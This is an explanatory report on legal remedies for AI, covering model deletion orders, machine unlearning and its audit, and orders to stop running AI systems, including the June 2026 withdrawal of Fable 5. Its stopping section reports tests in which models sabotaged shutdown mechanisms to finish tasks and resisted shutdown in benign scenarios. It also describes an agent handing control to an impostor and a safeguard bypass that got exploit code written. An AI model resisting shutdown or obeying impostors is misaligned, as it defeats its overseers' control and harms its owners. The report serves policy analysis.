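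If the bank's licence lets the developer withdraw the software, the bank has to delete its copy or break the contract. Otherwise the bank can refuse, and the FTC would probably need a separate case against it. If the bank were in another country, the FTC might have no case to bring. Withdrawal clauses make a later order much easier to carry out, so a regulator could require developers to put them in every licence.

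A model's influence can also survive without any copying. The developer might use the base model to write millions of practice exercises and train a new model on them. The new model would have none of the old one's parameters and would never have processed the children's messages, but it would still have benefited from them. The phrase "in whole or in part" may be broad enough to cover the new model, but no court has decided whether it is.

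### The records that a check would need

To trace the children's messages, an investigator needs data lineage, a record of where each dataset came from and which models it helped to train. General duties to keep technical documentation do not necessarily produce one. A useful lineage record would have four linked entries:

- for each dataset, its source, the legal basis for using it, and a hash (the short code, described earlier, that identifies a file);
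- for each training run, the datasets it used, the model it started from and the model it produced;
- for each model, every place where the company stores it, including backups;
- for each copy that left the company, the recipient and the terms of the licence.

The investigator can then follow the links from the children's messages to the base model, its three descendants and the bank. Without these links, she would have to ask engineers to remember what they used several years ago. Straub (2023) warns in *Algorithmic Disgorgement is Bad for Science and Society* that tracing everything that benefited from a dataset may be impossible if nobody kept records.

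The inventory must also be complete, and the company cannot prove that on its own. An auditor could search the company's storage for files with the hashes of the deleted models, but fine-tuning changes a model's parameters and therefore its hash. In 2025 Sally Zhu and colleagues published statistical tests that compare the parameters of two models to estimate whether they were trained independently. Such tests could reveal that a supposedly new model was derived from a deleted one. They would not detect a new model trained only on the deleted model's output, or a copy on a disk that the auditor never sees.

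Finally, the investigator might want to test whether a model still on sale had been trained on the messages. Membership inference attempts this by looking for signs that a model predicts a text unusually well. Jamie Hayes and colleagues tested strong versions of the method on language models in 2025. Under realistic conditions, the methods scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A result that weak would not persuade a court that a company had used, or stopped using, a particular child's messages.

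### Machine unlearning

Destroying the whole base model is expensive, so developers would prefer to remove only the influence of the messages. Machine unlearning means changing a model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

The reliable way to remove data's influence from a model is to train the model again without that data. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that can require less retraining. A developer divides its data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If the tainted data is all in one part, the developer retrains only that part's model, but if it is scattered among all 20, every model must be retrained. To benefit, a developer would have to keep data from each source together from the start. The method also works poorly for large language models, because each of the smaller models learns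 from much less text.

In approximate unlearning, engineers skip the retraining and adjust the finished model until it no longer answers questions about the unwanted material, while trying to preserve its other abilities. Experiments published in 2025 suggest that these adjustments often hide knowledge instead of removing it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness and found that the models kept, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When they compressed the models by storing each parameter in four bits, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. Zora Che and colleagues reversed leading unlearning methods with no more than 16 steps of further training.

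Leaving material out of the training data from the start works much better. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but the large difference between them suggests that a regulator should treat retraining on clean data as compliance and be sceptical of a quick adjustment to the existing model.

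There may eventually be an option between suppressing an ability in a model and fully retraining the model. Bruce W. Lee and colleagues first suppressed an ability, then trained a partly scrambled copy of the model to imitate the suppressed version. On small models and simple tasks, this removed the ability about as firmly as full retraining and used 60% to 80% of the computation. For a base model that cost $50 million to train, that would save $10 million to $20 million, if the method worked at that size.

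Most of these experiments tested whether a model had lost a subject or a skill, but a deletion order concerns particular records. If a local newspaper also printed the name of a child's school, a model retrained without the homework app's messages might still name it, so a correct answer would not prove that unlearning had failed. Failure to name the school would not prove success either, because the messages could still be improving how well the model processes children's writing.

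### Why the parameters cannot prove unlearning

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022), Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed that different data can produce the same model, so an inspector cannot tell from the parameters alone which data a company used.

During training, a program takes a small batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the model's parameters, and applies the average. Suppose a batch contains a tainted message that would change one parameter by 4 and a lawful text that would change it by 2. The program changes the parameter by 3. Two other lawful texts, with changes of 1 and 5, would have had the same effect, so someone who sees only the result cannot know which pair produced it.

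A real model has billions of parameters, and an exact match on all of them is much harder to find. Thudi and colleagues searched through many alternative batches and found some that came very close. A dishonest company could use such batches to write a false training log that omits the tainted data. It could then leave the model unchanged and claim to have unlearned the data. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only claim a company can offer for audit is that it carried out a particular unlearning procedure, designed so that outsiders can check each step.

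Teodora Baluta and colleagues disputed part of this in 2023. They worked out conditions under which no other batch could have produced exactly the same training step, and the real training records they examined met those conditions. The earlier forgeries had worked because the test tolerated small errors. A precise enough log may therefore prove more than Thudi and colleagues believed. Either way, the auditor needs the log as well as the finished model.

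In an audit of retraining, the developer could give the auditor a list of hashes for all the data it will use, and the auditor would check that none of it came from the homework app. The developer would then divide the training into 1,000 segments and save the model after each one. The auditor would repeat some randomly chosen segments on her own computers and compare the results, allowing for tiny differences between machines. By the rule of three, if the developer had cheated in 5% of the segments, repeating 60 of them (3 ÷ 0.05) would give her a 95% chance of catching it.

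A small dataset is easier to hide. Each segment in the example contains 10 billion tokens, so all five billion tokens of children's messages would fit into one. If the auditor repeated 60 segments, she would have only a 6% chance of finding the messages. She would do better to watch the training as it happens and control which files the computers can read. This is feasible for a run that lasts a few weeks, but the order has to provide for it before the run begins.

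### How much a small taint should cost

Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner when the agency adopted the remedy, justified it by arguing that companies that collect data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm built with it. She wanted firms to conclude that illegal collection was "not worth it".

Jevan Hutson and Ben Winters want more agencies to order the deletion of models, including harmful models as well as unlawfully trained ones. In passages that Wilf-Townsend quotes, they argue that the remedy "levels the playing field for law enforcement" and gives companies a reason to keep track of their data. An agency that orders deletion does not have to calculate what a privacy violation was worth, which courts find very difficult. A company that could lose its main product because of one bad dataset will probably check its datasets more carefully.

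Wilf-Townsend objects that the FTC's wording amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule. The order covers a model if any fraction of its training data was unlawful, whether or not that fraction made the model more valuable or harmed anyone. In the homework example, retraining the base model and redoing the three fine-tunings might cost $50.6 million ($50 million for the base model and $200,000 for each fine-tuning). The children's messages make up 0.05% of the data, so their proportional share of that total is about $25,000. By this crude measure, deletion costs the developer 2,000 times the messages' share.

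The measure is crude because a small dataset can matter a lot to one product. The messages may contribute almost nothing to the coding assistant but be the reason the tutor works better with ten-year-olds than its competitors do. Wilf-Townsend would have courts consider how much of a model's value came from the unlawful data, how blameworthy the company was, how much deletion would harm everyone affected, and whether a narrower remedy would work. A court applying this test might order the developer to destroy the tutor and pay for the rest of the violation.

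Kaminski objects that if a court has to establish how much value the data added, the test loses one of the main advantages of deletion, which was that nobody had to put a price on anything. The developer could partly address this by training two small models, one with the messages and one without, and comparing them. Results from small models do not always hold for large ones, but a court could order this comparison at the developer's expense and assume the worst if the developer had kept no records.

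Wilf-Townsend is right that deleting a large general-purpose model can be disproportionate, especially in private lawsuits. A claimant with a minor grievance could threaten to destroy a product worth billions and demand a settlement larger than the harm justifies. His argument is weaker for specialised models such as Everalbum's, which depended heavily on its users' photos. He accepts that the orders he studied may have been proportionate.

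### When the wrong company loses its model

In Kaminski's summary, Christina Lee objects that the FTC has combined two remedies under one name. The first takes away a model because of how a company obtained the training data. The second removes a model because its use harms people, as a manufacturer recalls a car with faulty brakes. A recall requires evidence of a dangerous defect but not of wrongdoing, and regulators usually try something milder first, such as a warning or a repair.

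Lee also argues that deletion often misses the company at fault, because several firms may contribute to one AI product. Suppose a debt collector misuses a chatbot built on another company's model. Deleting the model would punish its developer and cut off any hospitals and schools that use it, while the debt collector could quickly switch to a competitor's model. An order against the debt collector would do more good. Lee accepts that deletion may still be justified if the offence or the potential harm is serious enough.

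Straub's criticism is more practical. He asks how the FTC could know that a company had deleted everything, and how it could force a third party or a foreign company to delete anything. Developers might move to countries that do not use the remedy, and foreign partners could keep using a model that its American creator had deleted. Verifying deletion is the most serious problem, since it arises even when an American company cooperates. The other problems are real, but regulators face similar limits when they try to collect fines abroad.

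Straub proposes forcing companies to release the model to the public instead of deleting it. They would lose their advantage over competitors, which may deter them more than deletion would, and society would keep the technical progress. This might suit an algorithm for scheduling deliveries. It would be a poor remedy for privacy violations, because models can reveal their training data and a face-recognition system can harm people no matter who owns it. Straub would restrict access to data that can't be made anonymous, but he would generally still release the algorithm. A public release is also impossible to reverse.

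### Alternatives and what they require

| Remedy | What the company keeps | What has to exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the unlawful data | Its product, after a delay | Data lineage, a clean dataset, and an auditor who can observe the training |
| Licence payments | The model | A list of the people or works in the data, a way to find the owners, and a price |
| Ban on a particular use | The model, for other purposes | Logs or inspections that reveal the banned use |
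| Fine | The model | Legal power to fine, an estimate of the company's gain, and a means of collection |

Retraining is the closest substitute for deletion and may cost less than it seems, because developers replace their models regularly. An authority could give the developer in the example six months to retire the base model and require it to train the next version on clean data, with an auditor present. It could order the immediate deletion of the tutor, which benefits most from the children's messages. The authority would also have to prevent the developer from using the old model to train the new one.

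Licence payments suit copyright better than privacy. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books that it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files but not its models. IAPP's *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion* quotes Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild, as hoping that the deletion requirement will push developers to sign contracts with authors. Payment was possible because the lawyers could compile a list of books and look for their owners. No such list exists for most personal data, and payment cannot restore a child's privacy if the model still repeats her messages.

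A ban on use is easy to order, but it has to stay in force for years, and a later administration can lift it. In 2024 the FTC banned the company Rytr from offering an AI tool that wrote customer reviews, because it expected people to use the tool mainly for fake ones. The agency set the order aside in December 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Deletion is harder to undo than a ban, which one vote can reverse, because a company that has really deleted a model would have to pay to train it again.

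Fines require the least technical capacity, since the regulator doesn't have to trace a dataset or monitor a training run. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach, and a fine set too low leaves the company with both a profit and the model. A fixed charge for each month the company keeps using the model would work better. The company would have a reason to retrain quickly, and the regulator would only have to find out when the company stopped using the old model.

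## Ordering a running system to stop

A stop order is a binding instruction to suspend or withdraw an AI system or model that is already in use. Unlike a deletion order, it may have to work within hours, and it should leave the system intact in case the alarm was false. Laws and bills often describe the means of stopping as a button or a "kill switch". The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that the button is only one part of an institution. He asks four questions about any stop:

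- **Technical affordances:** what can people interrupt, how fast, and does stopping do harm of its own?
- **Interruption authority:** who may order a stop, and who can challenge the order?
- **Epistemic triggers:** what evidence justifies a stop?
- **Epistemic standing:** whose knowledge counts in deciding whether the danger is real?

### Escalators, chemical plants and trains

Deciding to stop a running system is simplest with an escalator, because anyone can see that a person is trapped, anyone may press the red button, and pressing it is usually safe. People can still fail to press it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders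 to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

Stopping a chemical plant suddenly can cause an accident, because a reactor that loses power while hot and under pressure may explode or release toxic gas. Trained operators have to shut it down in a fixed order. A worker who notices a leak may not know that order, so California lets any refinery employee recommend a shutdown but leaves the decision to the qualified operator.

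On a railway, stopping one train endangers the train behind it. In 1898 London's Metropolitan Railway made the guard of a stalled train walk back three-quarters of a mile, placing small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. On modern trains, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at London's Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. It worked, but nobody told them so. Seeing little response, about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

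A machine can also be more dangerous switched off than running. In July 2013 firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on the locomotive of a parked oil train and left the engine off, as railway instructions directed. The engine had been supplying air to the brakes, and the driver had applied too few hand brakes to hold the train on their own. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

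### Stopping an agent that several companies run

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to order stock, and one night the agent starts ordering far too much. The agent's program runs on a cloud company's servers and sends requests to a model on an AI developer's own servers. The program also holds passwords for the retailer's bank and fifty suppliers. Perez identifies six places where somebody could intervene.

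| Where to intervene | Who can usually do it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | AI developer | Instructions the model has already issued |
| The agent's access to accounts and tools | Retailer | The program may retry or find another route |
| The server running the agent's program | Retailer or its cloud company | The program can start again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | AI developer | The program, with requests already sent |
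| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export rules cover only their purchase |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Everything outside the building; the logs may be damaged |

None of these steps cancels an order that a supplier has already accepted. The retailer may notice the problem first but be unable to stop the model, and the developer, which can stop it, may see nothing odd in a request for 400 refrigerators. No company controls all six places, and no authority can order a halt at all of them.

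An agent may also resist being stopped. Perez cites artificial tests in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. In a benchmark of ordinary, harmless situations, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. Companies can partly work around this because a model only produces output, which a separate program must turn into action. If the bank cancels the agent's password, the payments stop whatever the model writes.

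Agents can also be too obedient. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A system therefore needs to verify who sent a stop command, because otherwise attackers could use the command against it.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

To find out how often anyone stops a harmful system, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400 using instructions he had fixed beforehand. After he removed incidents in which AI played only a minor part, 1,213 remained.

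Nothing stopped the system in 972 cases, or 80%. Among the 241 stops, companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. A technical cut-off inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, stopped only 32.

In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible if not for a legal or technical gap. Perez calls the gap legal if the technical means to stop the system existed but nobody had the authority to require their use, and technical if someone would have had to build the means first.

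| Type of harm | Cases with something missing | Legal gap | Technical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 139 | 92% | 8% |
| Societal | 143 | 90% | 10% |
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 286 | 83% | 17% |
| Physical | 64 | 20% | 80% |

The gap was also technical in 30 of the 35 cases involving autonomous agents, mostly vehicles and robots. A law that only gave officials the power to order a stop would therefore do little about the incidents most like those people fear.

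The 80% figure is easy to misread because the database collects things that went wrong, so a stop that prevented harm is less likely to appear in it. The database also includes harms that were over in seconds. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child in a California shopping mall. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez counts this as a case with no stop because the harm was already complete.

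Perez's finding that people rarely interrupt the harms in the database is much more reliable than his split of the reasons into legal and technical gaps. His instructions to both models were to count harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap. In 249 of the 506 legal cases, both models' outputs cited this rule as a reason. If all 249 were technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the split depends on one instruction. The two models' answers on whether a stop was feasible also matched in only 60% of cases, and Perez changed five of 24 difficult classifications on which the models had matched.

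### Forty laws, standards and company policies

Perez then examined forty instruments that govern AI, from statutes to companies' safety policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's AI law, and two laws or sets of rules each from China and South Korea. Thirteen of the forty are similar state laws on companion chatbots. If they counted as one, the share would be seven in 28, which is still low.

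Only three of the seven deal with a system in operation. The EU requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure, though providers do not have to comply until December 2027 at the earliest. Organisations using these systems must suspend them if they have reason to think there is a risk, but no public authority may trigger the stop itself. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can ask a company to activate an emergency shutdown when lives are in imminent danger, and the company must obey unless it has good cause to refuse. But the government can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function. Vietnam's authorities can require a company to suspend a system after a serious incident.

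Even these laws leave out much of what is needed to stop a system. The EU tells companies whom to inform but not in what order to act, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running. A Chinese rule on human-like chatbots requires providers to keep the records when they stop a service over a major security threat, but Perez found no general duty to preserve evidence during a stop.

None of the forty instruments specifies when a system may restart. Aviation shows how a regulator can handle this. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before anyone had established the cause. It set no date for the aircraft's return. In November 2020 it lifted the ban and listed the corrections each plane needed before flying again.

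Older laws, which a survey limited to AI rules will miss, can fill some of these gaps. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April the authority published a list of conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI added privacy information and an age check, among other changes, and the service returned about four weeks after the order.

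### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States had no such procedure when it stopped two AI models in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations working on cyber-defence. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

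Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's account from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He said the bypass gave users a working cyber weapon and described the order that followed as a last resort.

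The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no specifics about the danger. The company had seen the bypass technique used to find only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, no developer could release a new model.

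Two weeks of joint work followed. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

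On the public evidence, a worldwide withdrawal looks excessive. In later tests that support Anthropic's case, all eight of the other models it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic also says the government's testing centre judged both the old and the new safeguards to be extraordinarily strong. But the company ran the comparison itself, and the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders assess its concerns.

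### What the June order lacked

The most basic problem was the lack of a statute authorising such an order. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June set up voluntary testing before release and stated that it did not authorise compulsory licences. The Commerce Department turned to export law instead. The government did not publish its letter, but Bloomberg did four days later, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines it. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but its restrictions covered foreigners from every country. It also treated access to a model as an export, although users receive only the model's answers, not the model. Officials could reply that rivals can use those answers to train a copy, but the essay describes the legal basis as novel and uncertain. IAPP, an association of privacy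 professionals, suggests that the government targeted foreigners simply because export control was the only tool available.

A check on users' nationality would have let Anthropic obey the order without cutting off Americans. But it would have required collecting identity documents from hundreds of millions of people, and it would not have addressed the danger, since Americans can misuse the same bypass. An order to block the reported kind of request for everyone would have targeted the risk directly, and Anthropic could have carried it out because it could already sort requests by subject. The new classifier eventually did much the same.

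The government also published no evidence. A full description of the bypass could help attackers, but the government could still have said how serious the flaw was, who had tested it and whether other models shared it. War on the Rocks, a defence policy publication, identifies the real failure as the lack of a trusted process for checking the claim and choosing a proportionate remedy. Such a process was all the more necessary because Amazon both invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, and because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate ban.

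Finally, there was no quick way to appeal. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules that let courts review agency actions. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the order. Negotiations ended the controls a week later.

The stop also took a useful tool away from people who defend computer networks, which a security researcher quoted by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called an "own goal". The government also put informal pressure on OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied with the request but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

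### How the EU could stop a model

The European Commission has the statutory power to have a general-purpose model withdrawn, which Washington lacked. National authorities can make a company correct, withdraw or recall a risky AI system within at most 15 working days, and can act themselves if the company does not. They can also intervene when a system complies with the AI Act but is still dangerous.

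EU law also requires an authority to state the exact grounds for such a measure and explain how to appeal. The authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, although it can act first in an emergency. In a case like Anthropic's, the company would have received written reasons and could have asked a court to suspend the order.

These powers would still be hard to use against an agent that is spreading from one computer to another. They apply to the company that provides the model or system, and the Commission has no express power to make a cloud company shut down a server or a bank cancel an agent's password. The Act also does not specify what a provider must prove before a withdrawn model can return. A European order would probably cause less disruption abroad than the American one did, because a company can block users by location much more easily than by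 nationality. But European businesses that had built products on the model would lose access to it immediately.

### Making systems stoppable without breaking what depends on them

Perez would start with a legal duty to keep AI agents stoppable. Before an agent goes into use, every company whose help would be needed to stop it would sign a plan for doing so. The retailer's plan could name the person at the bank who can cancel the password at 3 a.m. and explain how she would check that the request is genuine. Such a plan costs little, and the companies could test it with a drill.

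He is also interested in chips that work only while a regulator or manufacturer keeps renewing their permission. This would be powerful but much riskier, because a fault in the renewal system could shut down thousands of harmless services at once. Attackers would also target the renewal system. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware written to reprogram its emergency shutdown controllers.

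His second proposal is an emergency power to give orders to cloud companies and other suppliers of an agent's infrastructure. The closest American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large developer to suspend or shut down a system after a serious incident. The developer would have to preserve the model and its records. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get an answer within five days, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The bill covers developers rather than cloud companies, and sets no time limit or conditions for restarting. It will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time the current Congress ends in January 2027.

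Perez's version would do more to limit mistakes. Each order would have to identify the activity to stop, give reasons, state the conditions for restarting and expire after a short period unless officials showed that it was still necessary. The expiry date matters because courts may be too slow to prevent damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the ban because officials had treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had exploded, but the government issued another. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez does not settle who should compensate users when officials stop an AI system by mistake.

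Better evidence would make mistakes rarer. Perez wants companies to see the developer's test records for the AI systems they use, and to report serious incidents to the authority and the developer at the same time. The authority would have to investigate any credible report and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. He would also give independent evaluators a legal right to inspect models. With that right, an evaluator could have run the Amazon test on other models in June, before the government decided whether to act.

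How much evidence officials should demand depends on what the stop would cost. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm from letting the system run for another day, and C the cost of a day without it. A stop is worthwhile when

p × H > C.

If H is €200 million and C is €10 million, officials should act once p is above 5%. If hospitals depend on the system and have no replacement, C might be €100 million, and the threshold would rise to 50%. A backup that cut C to €20 million would lower it to 10%. Officials can use the same calculation to decide when to lift the ban, because once a repair has brought p below the threshold, each further day of the ban costs more than it saves.

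Backups are therefore part of the power to stop a system, and Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI. He would also delay some irreversible actions, for instance by holding a large payment long enough for a person to cancel it. Copies of essential records would be kept where the agent cannot reach them. These measures cost money every year, but they also help when a system fails for ordinary reasons, such as a power cut. A hospital could test its backup by switching off its ranking tool for one quiet shift a month and having the nurses decide which patients the doctors should see first.
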